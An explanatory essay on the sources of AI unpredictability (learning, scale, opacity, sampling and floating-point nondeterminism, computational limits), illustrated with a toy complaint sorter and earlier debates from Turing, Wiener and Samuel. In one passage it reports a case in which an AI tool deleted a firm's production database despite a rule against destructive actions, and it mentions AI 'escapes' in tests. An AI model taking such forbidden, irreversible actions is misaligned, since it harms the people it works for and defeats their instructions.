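# The sources of AI unpredictability: learning, scale, opacity and computation

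## How AI models are trained and run, and the rival explanations of their surprises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes do things their developers did not foresee. A system may fail on a question that looks easy, show a skill that nobody set out to give it, or take an action it was instructed not to take. Researchers call such systems unpredictable, but they disagree about the cause. Some attribute the unpredictability to the fact that the systems learn. Others attribute it to their size, the difficulty of understanding their inner workings, or mathematical limits on predicting any computation of that kind. The disagreement matters in practice because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

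### How training produces a model

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that a programmer wrote. A current AI model is mostly a collection of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. A training program finds the weights, so nobody has to enter them by hand.

Suppose a shop wants to send each complaint to either its billing desk or its delivery desk. A toy model could do this with two weights, one for the word "charged" and one for the word "late". It adds the weights of whichever of these words the complaint contains to get a score *s*, and the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns that score into a probability that the complaint belongs to billing. A score of 0 gives 50%, a positive score favours billing, and a negative score favours delivery.

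The training data are old complaints that clerks have already sorted. Training also needs a loss, which measures how badly the model did on an example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so the loss is large for a confident mistake and almost zero for a confident success. Both weights start at 0. The first complaint reads "You charged me twice", and the clerk's label is billing. The model gives billing a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The training program then uses calculus to compute the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The slope for "charged" is −0.5, so raising the weight lowers the loss, and with a step size of 1 the program raises it by 0.5. The model would now give billing 62% for the same complaint, for a loss of 0.47. The other weight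 doesn't change because its word, "late", isn't in the complaint. The list of slopes is called the gradient, and gradient descent is the procedure of computing the slopes, moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this with the next examples.

Suppose the weights end up at +2 for "charged" and −3 for "late", and the model sorts nearly all the old complaints correctly. Then a customer writes, "I was charged a late fee." The score is 2 − 3 = −1, which gives billing a probability of 27%, so the complaint goes to the delivery desk. This happens because "late" almost always meant a late parcel in the examples, not because anyone at the shop wrote a rule that sends late fees to delivery.

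Large models are trained by recognisably the same procedure, though the recipe is far more elaborate and the weights start as random numbers instead of zeros. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that these models have billions or trillions of weights, which are "crafted", or perhaps "grown" or "found". A language model, the kind behind chatbots, trains on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In a later stage called post-training, developers adjust the same weights further, using examples of good answers or rewards for outputs that score well. In February 2026, heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in ability increasingly come from this stage. The result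 is general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and nobody lists all of those tasks beforehand.

### What happens when someone uses it

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights when they release it. A trained model whose weights stay fixed during use is called frozen. In learning in use, also called online or continual learning, the data a system receives after release keep changing its weights or its stored memory. If the shop's sorter learned in use, with the same step size as before, a clerk's correction of the late-fee complaint would raise both weights by 0.73. The next late-fee complaint would then go to billing, with a probability of 61%. The correction would also shift the probabilities for every other complaint that contains either word, including complaints the shop had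 already used to test the model.

The shop could also replace its two-weight sorter with a large frozen language model. Someone at the shop would write a prompt, the text that the model receives, containing an instruction to sort complaints, the names of the desks, and the complaint itself. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can process at once, and it must hold both the prompt and the model's reply so far. Rewording the instruction, or leaving yesterday's complaint in the window, can change the answer even though the weights stay the same.

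The model uses its weights and the prompt to compute a probability for each possible next token. For the late-fee complaint, these might be 70% for "billing", 25% for "delivery" and the remaining 5% spread over all other tokens. Software then draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the context and runs the model again to get the next. One run in four would send this complaint to delivery. The shop can avoid this by setting the software to always take the most probable token, but many applications keep the random draw. A long reply requires many draws. If the most probable token had a 90% chance at each of 200 steps, the chance of drawing it every time would be less than one in a billion.

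Some AI systems are agents, in which software carries out commands that the model writes, such as a command to change a database, and adds the results to the model's context. The random draw of a token can then have effects outside the conversation.

For the shop with the language model, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Already fixed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data, the loss, the rule for changing the weights | The final weights |
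| After release, weights frozen | The probabilities that follow from any given prompt | Which complaints customers will write, and what instructions the shop will add |
| Once a prompt has arrived | The probabilities for the next token | Which token the draw picks |
| Once the reply is complete | The reply | What clerks or other software do with it |

A model's output probabilities can be fixed without being known. Its frozen weights determine the probabilities for every complaint anyone could write, but people have worked out only a tiny fraction of them.

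### Turing, Wiener and Samuel on surprise

People were already arguing about that gap in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered an objection he took from Ada Lovelace. She had written that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, "has no pretensions to originate anything". One version of the objection holds that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," Turing replied, because he did too little calculation to know what to expect, or did it in a hurry and took risks. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences at once. The misrouted late fee is the kind of surprise Turing described, since one addition would have revealed it.

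Turing also had a harder case, a program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Someone who had the program could have worked out any reply by following its instructions. Prediction was hard because the observer could see only the replies. Neither size nor learning explains the difficulty, since the program was tiny and Turing did not present it as one that learned.

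Near the end of the paper, Turing discussed machines that a teacher trains, partly with reward and punishment signals. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing thus already distinguished understanding from prediction. He also described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, recommended including a random element in the search, and supposed that a very large number of solutions would be satisfactory. On this account, the lessons alone do not determine which solution the teacher gets.

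Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was much more alarmed. The line under the title of Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in *Science*, reads: "As machines learn they may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers." His main example was checkers. A simple checkers program weighs factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out which weights would best match the games won as opposed to those lost, then plays on with the new weights. The complaint sorter learns in much the same way. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines were markedly better at checkers than their programmers.

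Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make, sooner or later, but he worried that machines' speed would make that understanding come too late. A machine may have finished its task, or done its damage, long before anyone understands how it was working, much as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. He also wrote that automatic programming takes away the designer's "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. This is a third cause, separate from learning and speed, but the article doesn't distinguish between them.

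Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when the machine occasionally malfunctions. Wiener had called almost the same claim a popular error in May, and the version of Samuel's reply in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes an aside to Wiener by name. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or derived from those by rules the programmer specified. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) was still objecting to people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

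Both men could be right about the checkers program, because they were answering different questions. Samuel's claim is about where the behaviour comes from, and he has a good case, since a procedure he wrote derived the weights from the record of games. Wiener's claim is about what a programmer can foresee, and how soon. A person can write every rule of a procedure and still lose to what it produces. Samuel's answer looks weakest at the words "in advance", because he specified how the weights were to change but not the weights themselves, and the choice of moves depended on them.

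The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that researchers in early pattern recognition often justified machine learning by its perceived capacity for "originality", so not everyone at the time regarded surprise as a defect. This justification makes sense because people train a model when they cannot write the rules down themselves. They need behaviour that goes beyond what they had in mind, and some of it will be unwanted.

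### The explanations now on offer

The question returned to the news in 2026, after models entered real computer systems during tests. *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning of how unpredictable the technology can be* (Ruwitch, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, also described a mishap at a small company. In April, Jer Crane, who runs a car-rental software firm, asked an AI tool to find out why the test version of his website did not match the public one. The tool deleted the firm's entire production database, despite Crane's rule against doing anything destructive. The repair took three days.

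Chance may have played a part, since another draw from the same probabilities might have left the database alone. Beyond that, the story does not settle the cause, and the rival explanations would each fill the gap differently:

- Learning in use: a system that goes on changing after release is no longer the system that its makers tested. The philosopher Andreas Matthias built an argument about responsibility on such machines in 2004. On this view, something that Crane's tool met after its release had altered it. If the tool ran on a frozen model and stored no memory, the explanation fails.
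- The outcome of training: developers choose the data and the loss, but they cannot foresee what behaviour the finished weights will produce in new situations. Aguirre holds that learning to reach goals without explicit instructions makes AI "inherently unpredictable". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Ruwitch that a system's designers "really have no idea what it wants". Here the fault was in the weights on the day of release.
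- Scale: very large models show abilities and habits that smaller ones lacked, so experience with the small ones is a poor guide. Tests on a smaller version of the tool would have given Crane no warning.
- Opacity: nobody can tell from billions of numbers why a model produces the outputs it does, and so nobody can say what it will do next. In the same broadcast as Russell, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, put the weight here: "we do not know how these AI models work". An engineer who could read the weights would have seen the deletion coming.
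- Limits of computation, or superior ability: even that engineer might have failed. For some processes there may be no quicker way to learn the result than to run them, and a system more capable than the person predicting it may find moves which that person could not. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues along both lines and treats unpredictability as related to unexplainability but distinct from it. He prints Wiener's line about baffled programmers at the head of the paper, although his own argument would apply just as well to a machine that had never learned anything.

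## What it means for an AI system to be unpredictable

Some of the disagreement between these explanations comes from the word "unpredictable". Someone who calls the shop's complaint sorter unpredictable hasn't said what is to be predicted, by whom, when, and with what resources. Nobody can check the claim without all four, and changing them can make the same system seem easy or hopeless to predict.

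### What, by whom, when and with what

Suppose the shop uses the large language model. The owner usually can't predict its reply to a complaint word for word, but may find it fairly easy to predict whether the reply will name the right desk. The owner might instead want to predict a kind of behaviour, such as whether the model ever promises refunds, or a future capability, such as whether next year's model will handle complaints in Finnish. A good forecast of one of these may not help predict the others.

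An AI system's exact output is not always the hardest thing to predict about it. A program that sends every complaint to the delivery desk has perfectly predictable output. But to predict which of its decisions will be wrong, a forecaster has to work out where each complaint belongs, which is the job the program was meant to do. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, use a program of this sort to argue that keeping an AI system simple does not necessarily make its failures predictable. They want to forecast "validity", their word for whatever outcome people care about, such as correctness or safety. A passenger doesn't need to foresee every move of a self-driving car, only whether it will arrive safely. Someone who asks for the text of a wedding invitation may even hope for wording they did not expect.

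Yampolskiy defines unpredictability differently. His definition, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is an inability to predict precisely and consistently "what specific actions an intelligent system will take", even for someone who knows the system's final goals. He allows that statistical forecasts can still be better than guessing. He and Zhou's group could therefore both be right about the same car, if nobody can predict its individual moves but it is nearly certain to arrive safely.

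Predictability also depends on who is forecasting. Turing's Manchester program was hard to predict only for people who couldn't see its instructions. With today's models, the forecaster may be a person, the model itself (which can estimate its own chance of success), or a separate program trained on test results. People do rather badly. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants judged an AI as they would a person, so they distrusted it after one slip on a question that looked easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. Their probability forecasts had an average squared error of about 0.25, the same as answering "50%" every time. A calibrated predictor, meaning one whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, got 0.15.

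A forecaster at first has only the data and the training procedure, then also the weights and, just before a run, the prompt. After the model has replied, a filter can still check the reply before anyone acts on it. A forecast can also cover a period of use rather than a single reply. If a model handles 500 complaints and each independently has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one disaster is above 99%, although nobody can say in advance which complaint it will be.

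An earlier version of the same paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists computing power, memory, time, data and parameters among the resources that may limit a predictor. It also describes how some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method, or simply more thinking, reveals a pattern. The two-weight sorter's mistake over the late fee was a surprise of this kind.

### A definition that gives a number

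Zhou and colleagues turn these choices into a formula for unpredictability, *Q*:

*Q*(*p*, *E*, *F*(*b*)) = the minimum, over all *p̂* in *F*(*b*), of the average of *S*(*p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *i* is an instance, meaning one task, such as a single complaint. *s* is the AI system and *u* is the user.
- *E* is the "ecosystem", a distribution that gives how often each combination of instance, system and user turns up.
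- *V* is the validity of the outcome, for example 1 if the complaint reaches the right desk and 0 if it doesn't. *v* is the value that *V* takes on a particular occasion.
- *p* is the true probability of each outcome, given the instance, system and user. *p̂* (pronounced "p-hat") is a predictor's estimate of it.
- *F*(*b*) is the family of predictors that the forecaster may choose from, and *b* is the budget that limits them. Because of the minimum, only the best predictor in the family counts.
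- *S* is a score that compares the forecast with the outcome, and a higher score is worse. It must be a proper scoring rule, which means that on average the true probability gets the lowest score, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

The average is taken over the combinations that *E* supplies and over any chance in the outcomes. *Q* is the error that remains with the best predictor the budget allows. *V* specifies what to predict, and *F*(*b*) covers both the forecaster and the resources. The formula accounts for timing through the information that the predictor receives, and an extended version adds the system's past record and how far ahead the forecast extends.

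Suppose the model routes a certain type of complaint correctly 70% of the time, and nothing distinguishes the successes from the failures beforehand. The best forecast is then a 70% chance of success. Its squared error, known as the Brier score, is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 after a success and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 after a failure, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The log loss, which was used to train the two-weight sorter, averages −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. A forecast of 90% does worse on both measures, averaging 0.25 and 0.76. (The paper's general formula for log loss has a minus sign where a plus belongs, but its worked figure of 0.61 is right.) Even a perfect forecaster has some error here, so *Q* is 0.21 if *S* is the Brier score and 0.61 if *S* is the log loss.

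Because *Q* is an average, it can be low even when an agent occasionally causes a disaster that no one could foresee. Suppose an agent deletes a database on one run in 10,000, and nothing distinguishes that run in advance. The best forecast is 0.01% every time, and *Q* under the squared error is about 0.0001. That looks close to perfect predictability, but the owner of the database probably wouldn't call the agent predictable. A low *Q* is reassuring only if *S* and *V* give rare disasters enough weight.

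To show why the family of predictors matters, Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems, A to F, all with the same overall validity of 62.5%. If each trip either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who knows only that average must predict 62.5% for every trip, which gives a mean squared error of 0.23 for every car. If the forecaster also knows how winding the road is, a simple S-shaped curve relating windingness to the chance of success predicts car A well. A similar curve for fog works for car B. Cars C and D require both features, while E and F remain hard to predict with any simple formula that uses only these two, and there may be no pattern to find. Car A is better to own than E or F, because its owner can take the train when the road is winding.

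### Neighbouring ideas that come apart from it

Unreliability is the easiest to separate from unpredictability, because a system can be useless and still perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues describe a classifier that must send complaints to one of five departments and picks a wrong one every time. Its validity is 0 but its predictability is 1, since they define predictability in this example as the share of cases in which the best predictor correctly anticipates whether the classifier will be right.

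Their figures for two other classifiers don't fit that definition. One chooses among the five departments at random, so it is right 20% of the time, and they give its predictability as 0.20. The figure should be 0.80, because a predictor that always predicts "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time. The other classifier always names the same department, which accounts for 15% of the complaints. They give it 0.70, but the same predictor would score 0.85. They conclude that random behaviour makes a system much less predictable than the task itself would, but the corrected figures support only a weaker version of this claim. No predictor can score above 0.80 on the random classifier, whereas one that can sort complaints well could score between 0.85 and 1 on the other.

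Unpredictable behaviour is also different from unexplained behaviour. A passenger may know that car A fails on winding roads without knowing why. And because an explanation can come after the event, an engineer may be able to explain a crash that no available method could have predicted.

Surprise depends on what one person expected on one occasion, so Jer Crane's shock at losing his database is little evidence of how well a better-informed forecaster would have done. An unexpected result also does not show that a forecast was bad, since an outcome given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Someone who expects nothing in particular from a system will seldom be surprised by it, even if they would forecast its behavior poorly.

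The last of these ideas is indeterminism. In a deterministic process, the present state fixes everything that follows. The French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace argued in 1814 that a sufficiently intelligent "demon" with complete knowledge of the present could predict the entire future. Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) reports on theoretical deterministic systems whose future even such a demon could not know, so determinism doesn't guarantee predictability. Random processes can also be predictable in aggregate. We can't predict a single fair coin toss, but we can predict that a million tosses will come out very close to half heads.

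### Where chance gets into a language model

Zhou and colleagues divide a forecaster's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance, so more knowledge would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge or computing power, so more of either could in principle reduce it. In the 70% example, all of the leftover error was aleatoric because nothing distinguished the successes from the failures. If every failure turned out to involve a complaint typed in capitals, the error would have been epistemic all along, and a predictor that used this clue could remove it.

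The obvious source of chance in a language model is the random draw of each token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software makes this draw by laying the probabilities out along a line from 0 to 1. For the late-fee complaint, "billing" covers 0 to 0.70 and "delivery" covers 0.70 to 0.95. The software then gets a number between 0 and 1, and if that number is 0.81, the next token is "delivery". A setting called temperature widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities beforehand. In the paper's toy example with four options, the most likely option has a 64% chance at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2.

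The random number used in sampling usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a value called the seed. With the same seed, weights, prompt, software and arithmetic, the model will write the same text again. This makes the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty less firm. A customer who cannot see the seed has to treat the draw as chance, but someone who has the seed and can run the model could work it out. Whether sampling counts as aleatoric therefore depends on what the forecaster is allowed to know, which the word "unpredictable" does not specify.

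At temperature 0 the software normally takes the most probable token every time instead of choosing at random, but its replies to the same prompt can still vary. In an experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 in "New York City".

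The variation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. The errors inside a language model are usually tiny, but as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, a tiny error can swap the ranking of two tokens whose probabilities are almost equal. The model then bases every later token on a different text.

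Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most models, because the order in which the threads execute can affect the result. Thinking Machines quotes their explanation and says that it misses the main cause. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave the same result each time. Thinking Machines attributes the changes mainly to batch size. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums, so a customer's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. The experiment supports this account, because all 1,000 replies came out identical once Thinking Machines had rewritten the routines so that batch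 size no longer mattered. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of them.

Variation of this kind can change the accuracy and length of a model's answers as well as their wording. Yuan and colleagues ran four models without any random draw on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One was a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by around 9,000 tokens. That test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. The variation nearly disappeared when the calculations used 32-bit numbers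 instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

Getting the same output on different chips remains difficult because software picks different routines for each. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing the order of additions based only on the size and shape of the calculation, so that every GPU performs the same sequence. Training can also be repeatable. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), two independent reinforcement learning runs produced identical training curves.

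So most of what looks like chance in a language model looks that way only to the customer, and engineers can remove much of it if they accept a slower model. A repeatable model is still not predictable, because running it is often the only known way to find out its answer the first time. Agents also depend on the outside world, and as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed cannot keep a web page or a database from changing between runs.

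The Feynman replies also show that predictability depends on what one tries to predict. The most common of the 80 texts appeared in 78 of the 1,000 replies, so the best possible guess at the exact text would have been right less than 8% of the time. A forecaster who predicted only that the reply would put Feynman's birth in New York would have been right every time.

### Can anyone list the possible outputs in advance?

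Another way to limit AI's unpredictability is to distinguish what will happen from what could happen. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: unpredictable or unprestatable?*, call a process "unprestatable" when nobody can predict how its space of possibilities will evolve. Their leading example is the biosphere. In *Biology, not physics, holds the key to reality*, Kauffman and Roli argue that organisms keep repurposing their worlds in ways that no one could foresee even in principle. Roli and colleagues argue that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable, and that this limits what the systems can do. They connect the unprestatable with true novelty.

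The claim is easy to believe of a model that only writes text. It chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, and with 50,000 tokens there are 50,000²⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, or roughly 9.5 × 10⁹³ by Hydari and Iqbal's calculation. That list is too long to print, but a short program could specify it. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, see the rounding variation as an unintended step towards open-ended intelligence. Rounding can change which text on the list the model produces, but it cannot add a text to the list.

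The same list covers human writers, since every unwritten poem is already among the possible strings of letters, yet Roli and colleagues count some human art as unprestatable. If listing the strings is enough to state a model's possibilities in advance, it is enough for a poet's too. If novelty lies in what a text means or does, the list doesn't settle whether a model's output can be stated in advance. The command that deleted Crane's database was on the list, but its effect depended on software and access rights that no list of texts contains.

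One possible reply is that a poet can take up a new medium or invent a notation, while a frozen model can't add a token to its vocabulary. That difference is real for a chatbot, but the reply is less convincing for an agent that can write and run new software. Even a complete list of possible outputs is little help in predicting which one will occur. A fair coin has only two possible outcomes, and a single toss is still as hard to predict as a two-way event can be.

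### Two questions for each alleged source

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) notes that people often associate unpredictability with systems that go on learning, although frozen systems can be unpredictable too. The same reasoning applies to any alleged source of unpredictability: if the unpredictability remains when the source is absent, the source isn't necessary. Nor is the source sufficient if a system can have it and still be predictable.

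Chance is neither necessary nor sufficient for unpredictability when the target is success or failure. A model with a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic can still fail in ways that nobody foresaw, and a model that draws its tokens at random can still get an easy question right every time. Chance is sufficient when the target is the exact wording, because a few random draws among tokens of nearly equal probability make the wording unpredictable to anyone who can't see the seed. Whether learning, opacity, scale and the limits of computation are necessary or sufficient may also depend on the target, the forecaster, the moment and the budget.

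## What opacity is, and whether it causes unpredictability

People often explain AI's surprising behavior by calling the systems black boxes, meaning that we can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Philosophers call this opacity. They first developed the idea for computer simulations, such as those of the climate or particle collisions, and have since applied it to neural networks, the models behind most current AI.

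### Opaque to whom, and when

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of opacity in a 2004 book. In a passage quoted in *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021), he called many simulations opaque because nobody can directly inspect and check most of their steps. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, then distinguished a weaker sense from a stronger one. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning those that matter for knowing its result. It is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

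Both definitions make opacity relative to a person, and the weaker one also makes it relative to a time. The shop's two-weight complaint sorter may be opaque to the owner on Monday but not on Tuesday, after the developer has explained the formula and the two weights. It was never opaque to the developer. With a large language model, neither of them could know all the relevant elements if every multiplication counts as one. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, and a person who checked one per second without sleeping would need more than 220 years to check a single token.

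Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans in this way. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes "impossible" here to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so better tools could reduce what is impossible. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people involved.

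Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, added a third level, fundamental opacity, for processes that are opaque to everyone. The three levels differ in how much they generalise over persons and times:

- A process is opaque to X at time *t* if there is some relevant element that X does not know at *t*.
- It is essentially opaque to X if this holds at every *t*.
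- It is fundamentally opaque if this holds for every X at every *t*.

Boge and Grünke's test for the third level is whether Laplace's demon could follow the procedure. The simulation software of ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, can involve about a million lines of code, which may become 100 million when translated into machine instructions. The demon could read all of them, though no human could. A neural network is also a written-down procedure, so the demon could follow every step of it too. Boge and Grünke therefore treat the opacity of both as contingent on who is looking, although the summary in Grünke's thesis, *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (2022), leaves open that what a network has learned could be a source of fundamental opacity.

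In their formal version, Boge and Grünke replace "cannot know" with "does not know at any time", which is easier to write in symbols but weaker. It has the odd result that the sorter counts as essentially opaque to the shop's owner if the owner never looks at its two weights. Humphreys's wording avoids this, but anyone using it has to say what a person's nature prevents them from knowing.

### The kinds of opacity in one frozen model

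Suppose the shop rents a frozen language model from a developer over the internet, and the model sends a late-fee complaint to the delivery desk. There are several things someone might not know about this.

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a model can be opaque, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. The developer may keep the weights secret. If it published them, the shop's owner might lack the skill to use them. An engineer with both access and skill would still face billions of numbers, more than a person can reason through. A contract could give the owner access, and the owner could hire an expert, but the developer's own staff face the problem of scale too. Scale is therefore the only one of Burrell's reasons that could make it true that nobody understands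 these models.

Kathleen Creel (2020) divides opacity by what a person might not know, which could be the algorithm (the rules that assign a complaint to a desk), the structure (how the code carries out those rules) or the run (what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input). Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that trained networks are opaque in both algorithm and structure. A network develops its algorithm during training, so no programmer can say what it is, and nobody can see how the weights carry it out. The developer can record details of the run such as the seed, the chip and the batch size, which Thinking Machines found could change a reply even at temperature 0. The shop usually sees none of these, so the run may be opaque to the shop but not to the developer.

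Florian Boge's 2022 paper *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* makes another division, between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. Boge argues that the second kind of ignorance is new with AI, and illustrates it with an experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, whose network sorted particle collisions according to whether the particles involved were already known. When they statistically erased information about certain masses from the data, the network failed, which indicated that it had worked out those masses for itself. The same question applies to the shop's model, which may have learned what a fee is, or only that short, angry messages tend to be about parcels. Boge also points out that even in a network small enough to inspect, it isn't clear at first what the individual units contribute, so size isn't the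 whole problem.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, separate learning opacity from prediction opacity. Learning opacity is a lack of understanding of how training turned the data into the final weights. Prediction opacity is a lack of understanding of why the trained model gives the outputs it gives. They point out that designers may not understand the training process even with full access to it, and they attribute this to the complexity of the process itself. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, see nothing mysterious in how people train networks, since students in a first course often write the training procedure themselves. These claims are compatible. Duede and Davey are discussing the procedure, while Stein and Raidl are discussing what happens when a computer follows it through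 a very large number of steps, and a student can know the procedure perfectly without knowing what it will produce.

Prediction opacity matters more than learning opacity for forecasting a frozen model, because the weights and the prompt fix the output probabilities, however training produced those weights. Learning opacity matters most for forecasting a model before its training has finished, when there are no final weights to study.

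### The argument from opacity

Jason Hausenloy's remark that "we do not know how these AI models work" explains unpredictability only with some further assumption. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. To predict what a system will do, a person must know the elements of it that matter for its behaviour.
2. Nobody knows those elements of a large neural network.
3. So nobody can predict what a large neural network will do.

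Zednik similarly writes that interactions among the weights make it "almost impossible to understand, predict, or systematically intervene on" the way an input becomes an output, even for someone who knows the individual weights.

The conclusion follows if "elements" means the same thing in both premises, but it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. If the elements are the weights, the second premise is false for the developer. Duede notes that every weight in a network is open to inspection and that the network is "fully transparent" in a plain mathematical sense. If the elements are rules that a person could understand, the second premise is close to true, since methods for reading networks have recovered only some of them. But the first premise then becomes the claim that nobody can predict a system without understandable rules for its inner workings, which needs its own argument.

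Claus Beisbart, a philosopher at the University of Bern, found a similar ambiguity in Humphreys's definition. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, such as the state of the climate at each date, the steps are plainly relevant, but scientists can know them, so the simulation isn't opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody could know them all, but it's doubtful that every addition is relevant. For the simulation to be opaque, it must have steps that are both relevant and too numerous to know, and the definition doesn't specify what those are.

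#### A sealed thermostat

A thermostat in a sealed case can be completely opaque to its owner and still be predictable. The owner may not know whether it contains a computer chip or a metal strip that bends with heat. But after a year of recording the room temperature and whether the heating is on, the owner might find that the heating always comes on when the room falls below 19°C, goes off when it rises above 21°C, and stays as it was in between. The owner could then predict what the thermostat will do next almost every time.

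So the first premise is false as it stands. The owner does know the two temperatures, and someone might call these the relevant elements, but the owner learned them from the thermostat's behaviour, not from its insides. If anything that helps with prediction counts as a relevant element, the first premise is true by definition, and the second merely asserts what the argument was supposed to prove, that nobody knows enough to predict a neural network.

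The owner's method partly carries over to language models. As Zhou and colleagues suggest, a forecaster can train a separate program on a model's past successes and failures without examining the model's weights.

#### A program with nothing to hide

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which Beisbart mentions, is evidence that opacity isn't necessary for unpredictability, whether or not it is sufficient. The game takes place on a grid of squares, each either live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. These rules are easy to learn, and no part of the program is secret or too large to read. Yet the R-pentomino, a starting pattern of just five live squares, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into still and repeating shapes.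 People discovered this by running the game, because nobody could see it by looking at the five squares. The outputs of cryptographic hash functions are just as hard to foresee without running the functions, even though anyone may read their code.

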